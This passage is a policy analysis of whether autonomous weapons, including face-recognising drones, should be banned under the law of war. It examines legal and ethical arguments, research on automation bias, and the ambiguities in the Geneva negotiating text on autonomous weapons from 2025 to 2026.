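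Nathan Wood argues that the law of war supports no blanket ban on autonomous weapons. Existing law prohibits a weapon outright if nobody can direct it at a military target or if it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature. A weapon can be autonomous and have neither fault, as when Phalanx shoots down a missile. Wood's argument about capture would rule out only some lethal robots. Rosenzweig and Pacholska take a similar view of face recognition. They point out that almost any military equipment can be used illegally, so an imagined misuse doesn't make the equipment unlawful.

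These arguments are persuasive about current law, but they don't show that states should refuse to change it. Governments have banned weapons that some armies could have used lawfully, including anti-personnel mines, because they expected armies to cause too much harm with them in practice. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons that target people can concede that a perfect drone in a secluded valley would break no current rule, and still expect armies to send worse drones into towns.

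Some critics would object even to a perfect drone, because they fear that killing by machine would weaken humanitarian restraint even if the machine obeyed every rule. The law allows a soldier to shoot an enemy who is washing in a river, but soldiers sometimes can't bring themselves to do it. An autonomous weapon would fire if the enemy matched its target profile. Ramos writes that computers "mechanistically dehumanize targets" by reducing people to patterns of pixels. Sparrow accepts that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than its critics usually admit, but thinks that such killing may fail to respect the enemy's humanity.

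Rosenzweig and Pacholska reply that such ethical concerns should not affect a legal assessment, because the law already balances humanity against military necessity. That answers a lawyer who asks whether a weapon is legal today, but it is less useful to diplomats deciding what the law should be.

A better reply is that soldiers also kill out of fear, anger and revenge, which machines don't feel, and that commanders can order a weapon to spare more people than the law requires. This answers part of the objection, but such an order can protect people who are washing or asleep only if whoever writes it before launch thinks of them.

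Reluctance to kill may also prevent some mistakes. In both of Holbrook's experiments, participants who had first identified the target as civilian were less likely to reverse their decision than those who had first identified an enemy. They showed this bias even in a game with a robot that gave random advice. If soldiers share it, removing them from the decision would remove a bias that protects the bomb-maker's brother. Engineers could build the same bias into software by setting a high threshold for identifying someone as an enemy. But commanders could lower that threshold for every drone at once, which they can't do with their soldiers' reluctance.

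### What the Geneva talks could change

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Their negotiating text of June 2026 excludes attacks in which people determine "the specific target". Whether the text covers weapons that recognise individuals depends almost entirely on how governments read that exclusion.

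Rosenzweig and Pacholska's first operation would fall outside the text on any ordinary reading, because a commander on the ground orders the attack. The second is harder to classify because people chose the woman by name before launch, so a government could say that they had determined the specific target and the drone merely found her. The new rules would then cover a drone looking for any propane tank but not one looking for a named woman among thousands of people. On a stricter reading, nobody has determined the specific target until a person confirms that the woman in view is the one on the list, so the rules would cover this drone too. Drafters could remove the ambiguity with one sentence stating that a name, a photograph or a numerical description of a face is not enough to determine a specific target.

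The text would also leave out much of the software that people are supposed to check. Bot Mutiny, citing *The Intercept*, says the UN definition covers only a single system that both selects a target and strikes it, so Maven would not be covered. A government could probably also avoid the rules by making a face-matching program wait for an officer to press a button, even if the officer approved every match within two seconds.

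This weakens a safeguard that negotiators had already considered. In the May 2025 version of the text, as Kahn and colleagues quote it, states were to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", people's tendency to rely too much on machines. That tendency does most damage when a person approves a machine's recommendations, and many systems that work this way would fall outside the definition. To protect people from false matches, the rules would have to specify what counts as human approval, including what the officer must be able to see and refuse.

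On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, as *The Science Diplomat* (2026) reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write a text, but the governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

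The decision doesn't prohibit any weapon. Until at least late 2028, a government that wants to build a drone to find and kill a named person will be limited mainly by the existing law of war and its own policies. If the experts then produce a binding treaty that includes the Red Cross's ban, such a drone would be illegal for the states that join, however accurate its face recognition. A nonbinding text could still set a standard for how people must confirm an identity, but a government could drop that standard during a war.
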